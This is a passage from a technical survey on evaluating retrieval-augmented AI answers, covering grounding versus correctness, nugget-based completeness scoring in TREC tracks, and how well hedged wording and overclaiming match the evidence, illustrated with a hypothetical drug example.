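The newspapers also mixed up the denominators. The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers. Among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from 42% to 60%. Even with only 158 questions, that rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in incorrect answers from 11% to 6% could be. The questions weren't a random sample, though, because Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to fragments it could find.

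Full support is also a demanding standard. The overviews averaged three claims each, and one unsupported detail was enough to make an overview "not fully supported", even if its main answer had good support. Google may also have used other parts of the cited pages, or pages it did not cite. Webb acknowledges that Oumi could not see what Gemini received.

Google made three objections to the study. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, gives the company's fullest statement.

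- SimpleQA contains errors. Haas and colleagues' work confirms this, and wrong references probably make the overviews look worse than they are. But Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on the original and cleaned versions, so the effect seems small.
- The questions don't resemble real searches. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this was "somewhat valid". OpenAI had kept only questions that made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give false answers, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the set was meant for models without internet access. The 91% is therefore not an accuracy rate for ordinary searches.
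- One AI graded another. Oumi checked a small sample by hand. Among 25 correct overviews, it reports no false positives from its support judge and about 3% false negatives. That is some reassurance, but 25 overviews can't rule out a moderate error rate.

OpenAI also excluded questions whose answers change over time, so the test provides almost no evidence of how often AI Overviews repeat outdated facts, as in the drug Z example.

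### RetailBridge

In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. They simulated sellers and buyers, stored the resulting records in five tables and three collections of text, and used language models to write questions about the records. People checked the questions and kept 1,680, which make up a set called RetailBridge. Ten models each answered every question by searching the records, which gave 16,800 answers.

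One LLM judge compared each answer with the reference and agreed almost perfectly with human graders (kappa = 0.96). Another judge, which did not see the reference, checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim in the answer.

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,057 (42.0%) | 148 (0.9%) |
| Incorrect | 4,145 (24.7%) | 5,450 (32.4%) |

Only 2% of the correct answers lacked support. But support was a poor sign of correctness, since 37% of the supported answers were wrong.

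In the drug Z answer, sentence (b) is grounded but false because the leaflet is out of date. An outdated source can't explain the errors in RetailBridge, where the questions and the references came from the same records. More likely, many systems looked up the wrong thing. One question asks for the total revenue from whichever of Mark A.'s products received the highest rating in reviews. A system might find the orders for only one of those products and report their total, which would match the retrieved records but not answer the question. Choi and colleagues found that even the best model often chose the wrong tables or texts to search, with an F1 of 0.66 on that choice.

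A strict judge would reject that total because the evidence doesn't cover all the products, so some of the 24.7% may be due to a lenient support judge. The kappa of 0.96 applies only to the correctness judge.

### Does memory explain the difference?

In the larger set of Gemini 3 overviews, 57% of correct answers lacked full support, compared with 2% in RetailBridge. This is probably because models learn public trivia in training and can answer correctly whatever the links contain, but can't have learned the records of a simulated shop.

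There is some evidence that models can answer correctly from what they learned in training, without relying on retrieved passages. According to the Miami Herald article, Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, which suggests that it could already answer many of the questions. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a similar effect with scientific questions. Leading models without special constraints came closest to the reference answers, and the researchers used diagnostics to attribute this to parametric knowledge rather than the retrieved passages.

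RetailBridge is consistent with the explanation but provides little test of it, because its records are invented. A model can answer correctly only through retrieval or a lucky guess, so the study can't show how a model behaves when it could use its memory instead.

The studies also measured support differently. Choi and colleagues' judge was given everything the system had retrieved, while Oumi's was given only short fragments. Many RetailBridge answers need only a name or a number, while each overview contained about three claims. In the correct overviews, about 32% of the claims lacked support. If every overview had contained a single claim, the share of correct overviews without full support would presumably have been about 32% rather than 57%. Checking against full pages would probably lower it further. Xu and colleagues did that for other searches and found 11% of claims unsupported.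 These differences in measurement may therefore account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Asking the same model the same questions with and without search would better test whether memory explains the unsupported answers. If it does, they should be most common on questions that the model also gets right without search. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model answers correctly from memory and whether it answers correctly from the passages. Webb does not report such a comparison.

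Memory also can't explain why a quarter of all RetailBridge answers were wrong even though the evidence supported them. These answers show that a system can rely on entirely accurate records and still give a wrong answer.

### Should an evaluator judge grounding alone?

Many researchers who evaluate RAG systems judge only grounding. They argue that the model writing the answer doesn't control what is in the collection, so someone else is responsible for bad sources. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, makes a similar point about missing passages, warning that developers who attribute a retrieval fault to the writing model will fix the wrong part. Likewise, changing how the model writes won't bring the drug Z leaflet up to date. The judge's instructions in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) follow this approach by forbidding outside knowledge and requiring the judge to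 reject any detail missing from the source, even a plausible one.

Checking grounding is also practical because it doesn't require reference answers. *LongSearchEval* (2026) judged 16 models' answers to real web-search tasks using only the pages the models had cited. Human reviewers agreed with 94.5% of the 946 verdicts they checked. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of questions about AI policy, also judged its writing models by grounding alone. But it overstates what the score measures by describing it as the model's ability to be "truthful", since a model that accurately repeats a false document gets full marks.

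Some grounding scores are poor measures of grounding. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the score penalized only claims that contradicted the retrieved passages. Systems with passages scored about 0.90, while a model with no passages scored 0.978 because it had nothing to contradict. A score that also penalized claims the passages didn't address would not have this fault.

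The opposing argument is that users act on the answer and don't care which component caused an error. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, warn that grounding can create a false sense of reliability. They asked four chat assistants about 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine. They measured support from credible and non-credible sources separately, using classifications from a media-rating service and other lists.

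| Assistant | Supported by any cited source | By credible sources | By non-credible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |

Even on these topics, sources known to be bad supported very few claims, though those claims were concentrated in certain responses. When Qwen Chat did cite such a source, about 60% of the claims in its response relied on bad sources. The gap between the first two columns probably comes mainly from unrated websites. It is only a rough guide, because Qwen Chat's credible figure for health is higher than its overall figure.

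Rating sources wouldn't have caught the drug Z error, because the ratings apply to whole websites and an old leaflet on a government site would count as credible. An evaluator who wants to catch outdated passages has to check their dates or look for newer versions.

Removing unreliable sources also reduces coverage. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that a service can trust a collection it has selected, but the collection won't cover every question. The open web covers almost everything, but its quality is very uneven.

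The two positions lead to different verdicts on sentence (b). An evaluator who judges only grounding passes "100 mg" and leaves correcting the leaflet to whoever maintains the collection. That is reasonable if someone checks the collection. Otherwise, the system can get a perfect score while patients receive the wrong limit. Germain's invented championship would also pass, since Google reported his page accurately.

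An evaluator who requires answers to be true would fail both. But correctness alone is a poor standard for the model that writes the answers, because it rewards it for ignoring the leaflet and giving 75 mg from memory. The user can't verify that answer, and the model may keep giving it after the limit changes again.

Outdated passages mislead models. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a small Qwen model's answers matched current facts and how often they matched BoolQ's old reference answers. Without the accompanying passages, the model matched current facts more often by 2.7 percentage points, but with them it matched the old references more often by 12.2 points. Following the passages may well have improved the model's grounding, but its answers became less accurate.

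Checking grounding is enough to compare models that receive the same passages. Deciding whether patients can rely on the system requires checking each claim for both grounding and correctness, because reliability also depends on the document collection and the search. A grounded but false claim is a reason to inspect the sources and the search, while a true but ungrounded claim is a reason to find out where the model got it.

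The model can sometimes give an answer that is both grounded and correct by including the source and its date, as in "According to a 2020 leaflet, the highest daily dose is 100 mg." But the user asked for the current limit, and someone who overlooks the date could still take too much.

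## Completeness

Suppose the drug Z system had written only this: "In a 2019 observational study, people over 65 who took drug Z had about 20% fewer strokes." The sentence is true and P1 supports it, but many readers would conclude that the drug works, because the answer leaves out the randomised trial that found no significant difference. Checking the answer claim by claim can't catch this omission.

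Omissions are hard to notice because the rest of the answer can read well. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, warn that leaving out a contraindication may harm a patient even if everything else in the answer is correct. Experts who know the subject do complain about omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which covers questions about scholarly work, all ten experts raised some form of incompleteness without being asked about it. Some omissions made plausible-looking answers unusable in practice.

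### Three standards

An answer can be complete relative to the question, to the retrieved evidence, or to what is known. The original four-sentence answer about drug Z is complete only relative to the question.

| Standard | What the answer must contain | Drug Z answer | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Something on every part of it | Complete: it covers strokes and the dose | The model's reading of the question, or the search if no passage covers that part |
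| The retrieved evidence | Every important fact in the passages | Incomplete: it omits the trial in P2 | The model that wrote the answer |
| What is known | Every important fact that a well-informed person would include | Incomplete: it also omits the larger trials and the 75 mg limit | The search, or the collection if the facts aren't in it |

If the system had retrieved only P1, the one-sentence answer about the observational study would meet the second standard on strokes. The third standard is the one users care about, but a model that answers only from its passages can't meet it if the passages lack the facts.

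### Asking a judge what is missing

The simplest check is to show an LLM judge the evidence and the answer and ask whether anything important is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical notes written from consultation transcripts. They made flawed copies of sound notes by removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. They then measured how reliably judges scored the flawed copy below the original. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs reached 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 for omissions.

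The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the sound ones. A more cautious version caught 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several judgments didn't produce usable detection.

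*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that review answer keys. Qwen2.5-72B caught 86% of the wrong entries that the researchers inserted, but restored only 37.5% of the correct entries they deleted. Even 37.5% may overstate its ability to identify missing answers, because it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already right.

According to Fox and colleagues, omissions are hard to judge because they leave no text for the judge to examine. With a list of necessary facts, the judge can check whether the answer includes each one instead of asking only whether it is complete. Evaluators of question answering have used such lists for more than twenty years.

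### Nuggets in 2003

The method dates from 2003, when Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, described a trial with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" For each question, a NIST assessor did the following:

1. List the relevant facts, or nuggets, using all the systems' responses and a definition by the person who wrote the question. A nugget had to be a fact whose presence the assessor could judge with a yes or no.
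2. Mark the vital nuggets.
3. Go through each response and mark the nuggets it contains, counting repeated ones once.

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets. Three were vital: his acting, his accident and his treatment. One system's response mentioned his acting, his accident and his campaigning for people with spinal cord injuries. Recall is the share of vital nuggets present, so it was 2/3, because the response left out his treatment and the campaigning was not vital.

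Recall alone would give a perfect score to a system that returned its entire document collection. Precision would normally prevent this, but it requires counting every fact in a response, including those not on the list, and the assessors found that unworkable. Voorhees used length instead. A response could have 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contained, vital or not. Within that allowance precision was 1, and beyond it precision was the allowance divided by the length. The final score combined recall R and precision P:

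F = (β² + 1)RP / (β²P + R)

A larger β gives recall more weight, and the trial used β = 5. The Reeve response was allowed 300 characters and used about 170, so P was 1 and F was 26 × (2/3) / (25 + 2/3), or about 0.68.

A second assessor independently made a list for each question and judged the same responses. The two sets of scores ranked the eight systems almost identically, with only one pair of near-equal systems changing places. But the second assessors scored every system higher, by up to 0.11. NIST's *Proceedings* for that year's question-answering track list definition questions as one of three types that TREC scored separately.

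### Strict vital recall and half credit

TREC's RAG track revived nuggets in 2024. It capped answers at 400 words instead of scoring their length, and added a label for nuggets that an answer contains only in part. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define several scores, including these two:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully present / all vital nuggets

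half-credit vital recall = (fully present + 0.5 × partly present) / all vital nuggets

The strict version is TREC's main score. For drug Z, an assessor who read the three passages might list three vital nuggets:

| Vital nugget | In the answer | Strict | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observational study found fewer strokes among users over 65 | Partly: the answer links the drug to fewer strokes but not to such a study | 0 | 0.5 |
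| A randomised trial found no significant difference | No | 0 | 0 |
| The highest daily dose is 100 mg | Fully | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | | 1/3 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 |

The half point is generous because it goes to "Drug Z prevents strokes", which is false. The full point is worse because the dose nugget is out of date. If the list had 75 mg instead, strict recall would fall to 0 and half-credit recall to about 0.17.

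Vital recall ignores citations, which TREC's RAG track scores separately. In TREC's RAGTIME track, a nugget counts only if the answer mentions it correctly and grounds it in citations, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026). If "Drug Z is taken with food" were on the nugget list, the drug Z answer would get credit for it in the RAG track but not in RAGTIME, because the answer cites the wrong passage.

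### Automatic and human nuggets

In 2024, NIST assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of facts from scratch. The organisers therefore built AutoNuggetizer, in which GPT-4o reads the relevant passages in batches and updates a list of up to 30 short facts after each batch. It then labels each fact "vital" or "okay", keeps the 20 most important, and checks every system's answer against them. For some questions, assessors edited GPT-4o's draft list instead, which took about an hour.

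Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues show two scorings of one answer to a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The fully automatic list had nine vital nuggets, of which GPT-4o found four in full and three in part, so strict recall, which counts only full matches, was 0.44. The edited list had six, of which the assessor found only one, so strict recall was 0.17. Both lists included the nugget that the rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. GPT-4o accepted the answer's wording, that they took captives "to the coast", as a full match, but the assessor rejected it.

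Disagreements of this kind largely average out over many questions. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared fully automatic scores with human ones for 45 systems. Kendall's tau for strict vital recall was 0.887 on the 36 questions with edited lists and 0.727 on 20 others for which assessors wrote the lists. Assuming no ties, the automatic and human scores ranked about 6% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders in the first case and 14% in the second.

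Agreement was much weaker when the researchers ranked the systems separately for each question. Tau averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the lists and the score. For strict vital recall with edited lists it was 0.49, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. Pradeep and colleagues therefore consider the automatic method unsuitable for diagnosing individual answers. Using the edited lists and leaving only the checking to GPT-4o raised this tau to 0.66, so a developer with limited money for human work should probably spend it on the lists.

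GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors when both checked answers against the same lists. These are the labels for the 36 questions with edited lists, counting all nuggets and not just vital ones:

| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fully present | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partly present | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Absent | 57.9% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o labeled fewer nuggets fully present than the assessors did, but it also labeled fewer absent. It used the middle label more often, and it appears stricter because the strict score counts that label as zero. If the middle label received half credit, the average score would be about 39% with the assessors' labels and about 37% with GPT-4o's, so most of the apparent strictness would disappear.

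Pradeep and colleagues caution that another model or prompt might behave differently, and in 2025 the model scored systems higher than the assessors did, the reverse of 2024. The four systems for which Upadhyay and colleagues report higher scores from GPT-4.1 were typical. Using the same edited nugget lists as the assessors, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems a higher strict vital recall, by 0.03 to 0.16 and by 0.09 on average. The questions were also longer in 2025, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the reversal. The model's ranking of the systems was still close to the assessors'. Only 14 of the 190 pairs of systems changed order in the published, rounded scores, a tau of about 0.83. As in 2024, agreement on vital recall was weakest when models did every step and strongest when people had edited the nuggets.

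Who writes the list of nuggets can change the scores far more than who checks answers against it. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 track, in which GPT-6.1 Sol checked answers to the same 25 questions against both human and automatic lists. The median strict vital recall was 0.488 with the human lists and 0.155 with the automatic ones. A vital recall of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what wrote the list.

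### Covering every part of the question

Questions in the 2025 track had several parts. One asked about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. An answer could contain many vital nuggets on pay and nothing on equipment. The organisers therefore added a second score, sub-narrative coverage, which they compute as follows:

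1. Split the question into simple parts, called sub-narratives. GPT-4.1 produced the final draft of these, and people reviewed and edited it.
2. Assign each nugget to the part it helps to answer, adding a new part if none fits.
3. Count a part as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets.
4. Divide the number of covered parts by the number of parts.

Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with five nuggets on four parts of the sports question. The answer fully contains the nuggets on pay and society, so it covers those two parts. It only partly contains the nugget on culture and one of the two on business, and it lacks the other business nugget. Coverage is therefore 2/4. Of the three vital nuggets, only the one on pay is fully present, so strict vital recall is 1/3.

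The new score is close to the first standard, completeness relative to the question. It is usually higher than vital recall because one nugget is enough for each part. Kun-Third, for example, had a vital recall of 0.39 but a coverage of 0.70. The two scores can rank systems differently. The system uema2lab_B4 had slightly more of the vital nuggets than the system "combined" (0.33 against 0.32) but covered fewer parts (0.55 against 0.63).

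The original drug Z answer covers one of the two parts, because it fully contains the nugget on the dose but neither nugget on strokes. The one-sentence answer at the start of this section would also cover one part, the one on strokes. It would get full credit for that part even though it omits the trial, so coverage can't replace vital recall when the evidence conflicts.

### Tracing omissions in medical answers

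In an unusually large expert study, Kim and colleagues tracked necessary facts from the search to the final answer. GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with and without RAG. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgments of the passages, citations and answers. To measure completeness, the study compared the answers with 1,924 "must-have statements" taken from expert answers, which serve the same purpose as vital nuggets. An answer earned half credit for each statement it partly contained.

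The 16 passages retrieved for each question and given to the models covered only 40.7% of the must-have statements on average, and for 31% of the questions none of the passages was relevant. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the statements, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%.

The researchers then grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to the evidence for each one in the RAG run, and measured how completely each model's answers contained them with and without RAG.

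| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o without RAG | GPT-4o with RAG | Llama without RAG | Llama with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Compared with answers from memory, RAG answers contained more of the necessary facts when the model retrieved and cited the evidence for them, and fewer otherwise. The models had included some of the facts in the last row when they answered from memory, but giving them passages that lacked those facts apparently led them to leave the facts out. Overall, GPT-4o's completeness fell by 0.3 percentage points and Llama's by 5.3.

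The first two rows don't prove that citing a passage makes an answer more complete. When a model includes a fact, it often cites a passage for it, so the first row partly selects for statements the model would have included anyway. But without RAG, GPT-4o's completeness was almost the same for both groups (63.7% and 63.2%), so the statements in the second row were probably not much harder for it to recall.

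RAG also made the answers less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's answers in which every statement was factual fell from 68.0% without RAG to 62.0% with it, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. The factuality figures are less certain than the completeness figures because the experts agreed less about factuality (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, compared with 0.74 for completeness).

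This part of the study used a basic RAG system that searched once, using the question as written. An improved version searched with the model's own draft answer and filtered out irrelevant passages. On 45 published clinical cases, Llama's completeness was 42.8% without RAG, 44.2% with the basic system and 45.4% with the improved one, but with so few cases the difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance. Stronger models may have less to gain. On the larger set of 1,278 cases, GPT-5.4's diagnostic accuracy was 5.0 points lower with the basic system than without RAG, and 1.0 point lower with the improved one.

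### Completeness and brevity

A longer answer has room for more nuggets. In the 2026 track, where answers could run to 1,024 words, Zendel and colleagues compared answer length with the share of nuggets present, question by question. The average rank correlation was 0.42 with one set of human nugget lists and 0.72 with automatic ones. The longer answers also came from different systems, so length may not be the cause. But the score doesn't penalize a system for adding every fact it can find.

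People don't always prefer the more complete answer. Assessors compared answers from two of the team's systems, one built on the open model GLM-5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The GLM-5 system's answers contained a smaller share of the vital nuggets (0.85 against 0.89), yet the assessors favoured them on 13 of 17 questions. On a question about school safety, the GLM-5 answer contained a quarter of the vital nuggets and the GPT-5.6 Sol answer three quarters. The GLM-5 answer won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other answers, while the GPT-5.6 Sol answer won six, lost six and tied two.

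The GLM-5 system's answers were easier to read and shorter, averaging 805 words against 951. But the assessors' preference for them was no stronger on questions where the gap in length or readability was larger, so their structure or tone may have mattered more. On a second set of 25 questions, assessors wrote their own nuggets before comparing the answers and rated the GPT-5.6 Sol system higher, though its lead was not statistically significant. Listing the necessary facts first may have made them value completeness more, but the questions were also different.

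Voorhees's length allowance is one way to discourage padding, but evaluators must decide how much weight to give brevity. With β = 5, a system whose responses averaged 936 characters came first, but a system that averaged 165 characters overtook it when precision counted for more. A word limit is simpler but doesn't reward answers for being shorter than the limit. Evaluators can also report length beside recall. In the early 2024 results from Pradeep and colleagues, some systems had much higher vital recall than others whose answers were the same length.

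An answer can be both complete and short if it leaves out facts nobody asked for. This version contains all three vital nuggets in 36 words: "A 2019 observational study linked drug Z to about 20% fewer strokes in people over 65, but a 2023 randomised trial found no significant difference. A 2020 leaflet gives a limit of 100 mg a day." Ten of the original answer's 24 words were about food and the approval date.

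### Who decides what is vital

Strict vital recall depends heavily on which nuggets someone marks as vital, and models mark more nuggets as vital than people do. In the 2024 comparison, assessors marked about 60% of their nuggets as vital, and GPT-4o marked 66–70% of its own for the same questions. GPT-4o's lists were also longer, so a good answer needed about 12 or 13 facts by its lists and eight or nine by the assessors'.

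Models' ratings of importance also differ. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade how much the loss of various clinical details would matter, and agreement was low (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and more details. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the must-have statements for the exam-style questions. A medical student who labelled 293 of the candidate statements agreed with 81% of its choices (kappa 0.55). Some of the facts counted as omissions in that study may therefore be ones that another expert would consider optional.

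People can find it hard to call any nugget vital. In 2026, the lists for two of the 25 questions with human nuggets contained no vital ones. Every answer to those two questions scored zero, so the highest possible average across all 25 was 0.92.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people should decide what matters and that models should only check whether answers contain it. If a model proposes the nuggets, the evaluation may reward answers for resembling what a model would write. Dietz argues that having people correct the model's list is not enough, because the list anchors their judgment. The TREC results are compatible with this. Tau between automatic and human scores was 0.83 on 20 of the questions with edited lists and 0.73 on the 20 questions for which people wrote the lists unaided. But the two sets contained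 different questions, and assessors who spend an hour editing a list are evidently doing more than approving it.

In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads anonymous answers in random order and highlights or notes what matters. A model then turns the notes into clearly worded nuggets and shows which answers contain them. The expert sorts the nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". In the drug Z example, "Drug Z prevents strokes" could go under "avoid", so an answer containing it would lose points instead of gaining half a point. Dietz doesn't test whether the prototype produces better lists than the alternatives.

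Even a careful expert needs to know who is asking to decide what a complete answer must include. A patient deciding whether to take drug Z needs the trial result and the current dose limit, while a researcher might also need the size of each study. The expert also needs sources beyond the retrieved passages, because P1, P2 and P3 don't give the 75 mg limit.

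## Wording as strong as the evidence allows

The observational study, P1, supports the sentence "People over 65 who took drug Z had fewer strokes". An answer that cites it for "Drug Z prevents strokes in older adults" is overclaiming, because the wording is stronger than the evidence. Wording can also be too weak. "The limit may be somewhere around 100 mg a day" casts doubt on a number that the leaflet states plainly.

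A strict grounding check catches some overclaims but can't detect needless hedging, because a passage that supports a firm claim also supports a weaker one.

### Three things to compare the wording with

When an answer sounds sure or unsure, an evaluator can compare that expressed confidence with:

- the evidence, by asking whether the wording claims more or less than the passages allow;
- the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from how consistently the model gives the same answer;
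- the track record, meaning how often statements with such wording prove right.

These comparisons can lead to different verdicts on "The highest daily dose of drug Z is 100 mg". If the model gave 100 mg every time someone asked, the unhedged wording would match its internal confidence. But the claim is false, so it would lower the accuracy of the model's unhedged statements. The leaflet used as evidence does give 100 mg, but the wording leaves out that the leaflet dates from 2020.

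*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "faithful calibration", in which a model's wording matches its internal confidence, from "factual calibration", in which the wording matches its accuracy. The paper points out that a model can appear factually calibrated while its words misrepresent its internal confidence.

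Someone who has only the answer and the passages can compare the wording with the evidence, but not with the model's internal confidence or its track record. Estimating internal confidence requires running the model many times, and measuring a track record requires many answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

### Internal confidence

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a hedge such as "I think" has a settled meaning for a model, even if people would use it differently. They had each of 13 models answer a question, then sampled K more responses to the same question. An LLM judge counted how many of these contradicted a given sentence s from the original answer:

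confidence in s = 1 − (contradicting responses / K)

If two of ten further responses contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.8. Liu and Cohan averaged the confidence over all sentences in which a model used the same hedge. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge.

For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average within the same dataset and by 0.26 on a different one. All 13 models did worse when the dataset changed. For most models, the hedges ranked in a fairly similar order across datasets, but this was partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, so a reader can't assume that this model is more confident when it writes "probably" than when it writes "perhaps".

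Consistency is a particularly doubtful measure for RAG answers. A model with the leaflet in its prompt will probably repeat 100 mg every time. That consistency reflects how clearly the leaflet states the number and has little to do with whether the number is still right.

### Track record

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, October 2026) reports how often differently hedged statements were right. Their system gives two-part answers in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." The table covers only Y, which comes from the model's own knowledge.

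| Wording of Y | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Qwen3.5-35B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Llama 3.1 8B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

With both models, less confident wording went with lower accuracy, as it should. But Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers. Those answers were right 58.7% of the time, close to the 62% for all its answers, so a reader could infer almost nothing from plain wording about whether an answer was right.

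A small, separately trained model estimated how likely each remembered fact was to be true, and the system passed that estimate to the answering model as a phrase. The figures therefore show what hedges can achieve with this help, but not how the answering models hedge without it. Each question also appeared four times with different supplied facts, so the 99 "not sure" answers may come from far fewer questions.

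In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied hedges that models added without being asked. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions without retrieval, each once in full and once with its main subject removed, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was a useful warning. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and 11.1% of the right answers had one.

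The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. It was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Hedging of wrong answers rose only slightly when the subject of the question was removed, from 22.3% to 27.3%, and this change could be due to chance.

These percentages depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" but not "likely", which Pham and Tran put in their middle group. Sadi and colleagues' two raters first reached a kappa of only 0.50 on the wording. They then reread the definitions, scored the wording again and agreed completely.

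Readers also interpret hedges differently. Qwen's middle group was overconfident by 28 percentage points if a reader takes "likely" to mean a 70% chance, but by only 13 if the reader takes it to mean 55%. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore describe a hedge by a distribution of the probabilities that readers might assign to it. They use a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its mean, α / (α + β), is the typical reading, and the sum α + β is larger when readers agree more closely. However, they used language models in place of human readers when they built their list of hedges.

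A model's good track record doesn't show that the evidence supports a particular sentence. A model whose unhedged statements are right 95% of the time can still write "prevents" when its only source is an observational study.

### Five ways to overclaim

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, offer the most direct way to compare wording with evidence. They describe "citation laundering", in which an answer cites a real and relevant source for a claim stronger than the source allows. Their benchmark, ForceBench, which dates from May 2026, tests for it along five axes. These are examples from the benchmark, slightly shortened:

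| Axis | What the passage supports | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of developmental disorders in the child | It results in a risk of up to 40% |
| Modality | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In children with prolonged convulsive seizures, levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin | The same result, for patients of any age |
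| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine casinos now |
| Number | Ebola's reproduction number is typically about 1.5 to 2.0 | It is 2.0 |

The rule is that a claim c must not have more force than its evidence e:

force(c) ≤ force(e)

Force here has a value on each of five axes, and the claim must not exceed the passage on any of them. The evidence includes the passage's own caveats but not outside knowledge.

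Some claims can't be ranked against each other. "Drug Z may prevent strokes in all adults" is more cautious than "Drug Z prevents strokes in people over 65", but it covers more people. Wang and colleagues avoid such cases by comparing only claims that differ mainly in one respect.

### Testing judges with pairs of claims

Each ForceBench item has one passage and two claims, a "safe" one that the passage supports and a "raised" one that goes too far on one axis. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate items, and their decisions agreed with a kappa of 0.78. After resolving disagreements and checking quality, the researchers accepted 283. They drew a balanced set of 200 from these and removed two whose raised claims added unrelated content, leaving 198.

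A judge scores the two claims separately against the passage and should give the safe one the higher score. The monotonicity violation rate, or MVR, is the share of pairs in which it doesn't:

MVR = (pairs where s_raised ≥ s_safe) / all pairs

where s_raised and s_safe are the scores of the two claims. The researchers also report the average of s_safe − s_raised, which shows how far apart the judge puts the claims.

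Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash each judged every pair under four prompts, which gave 792 results per prompt.

| What the prompt asked | Violations | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the passage supports the claim | 47.2% | 0.33 |
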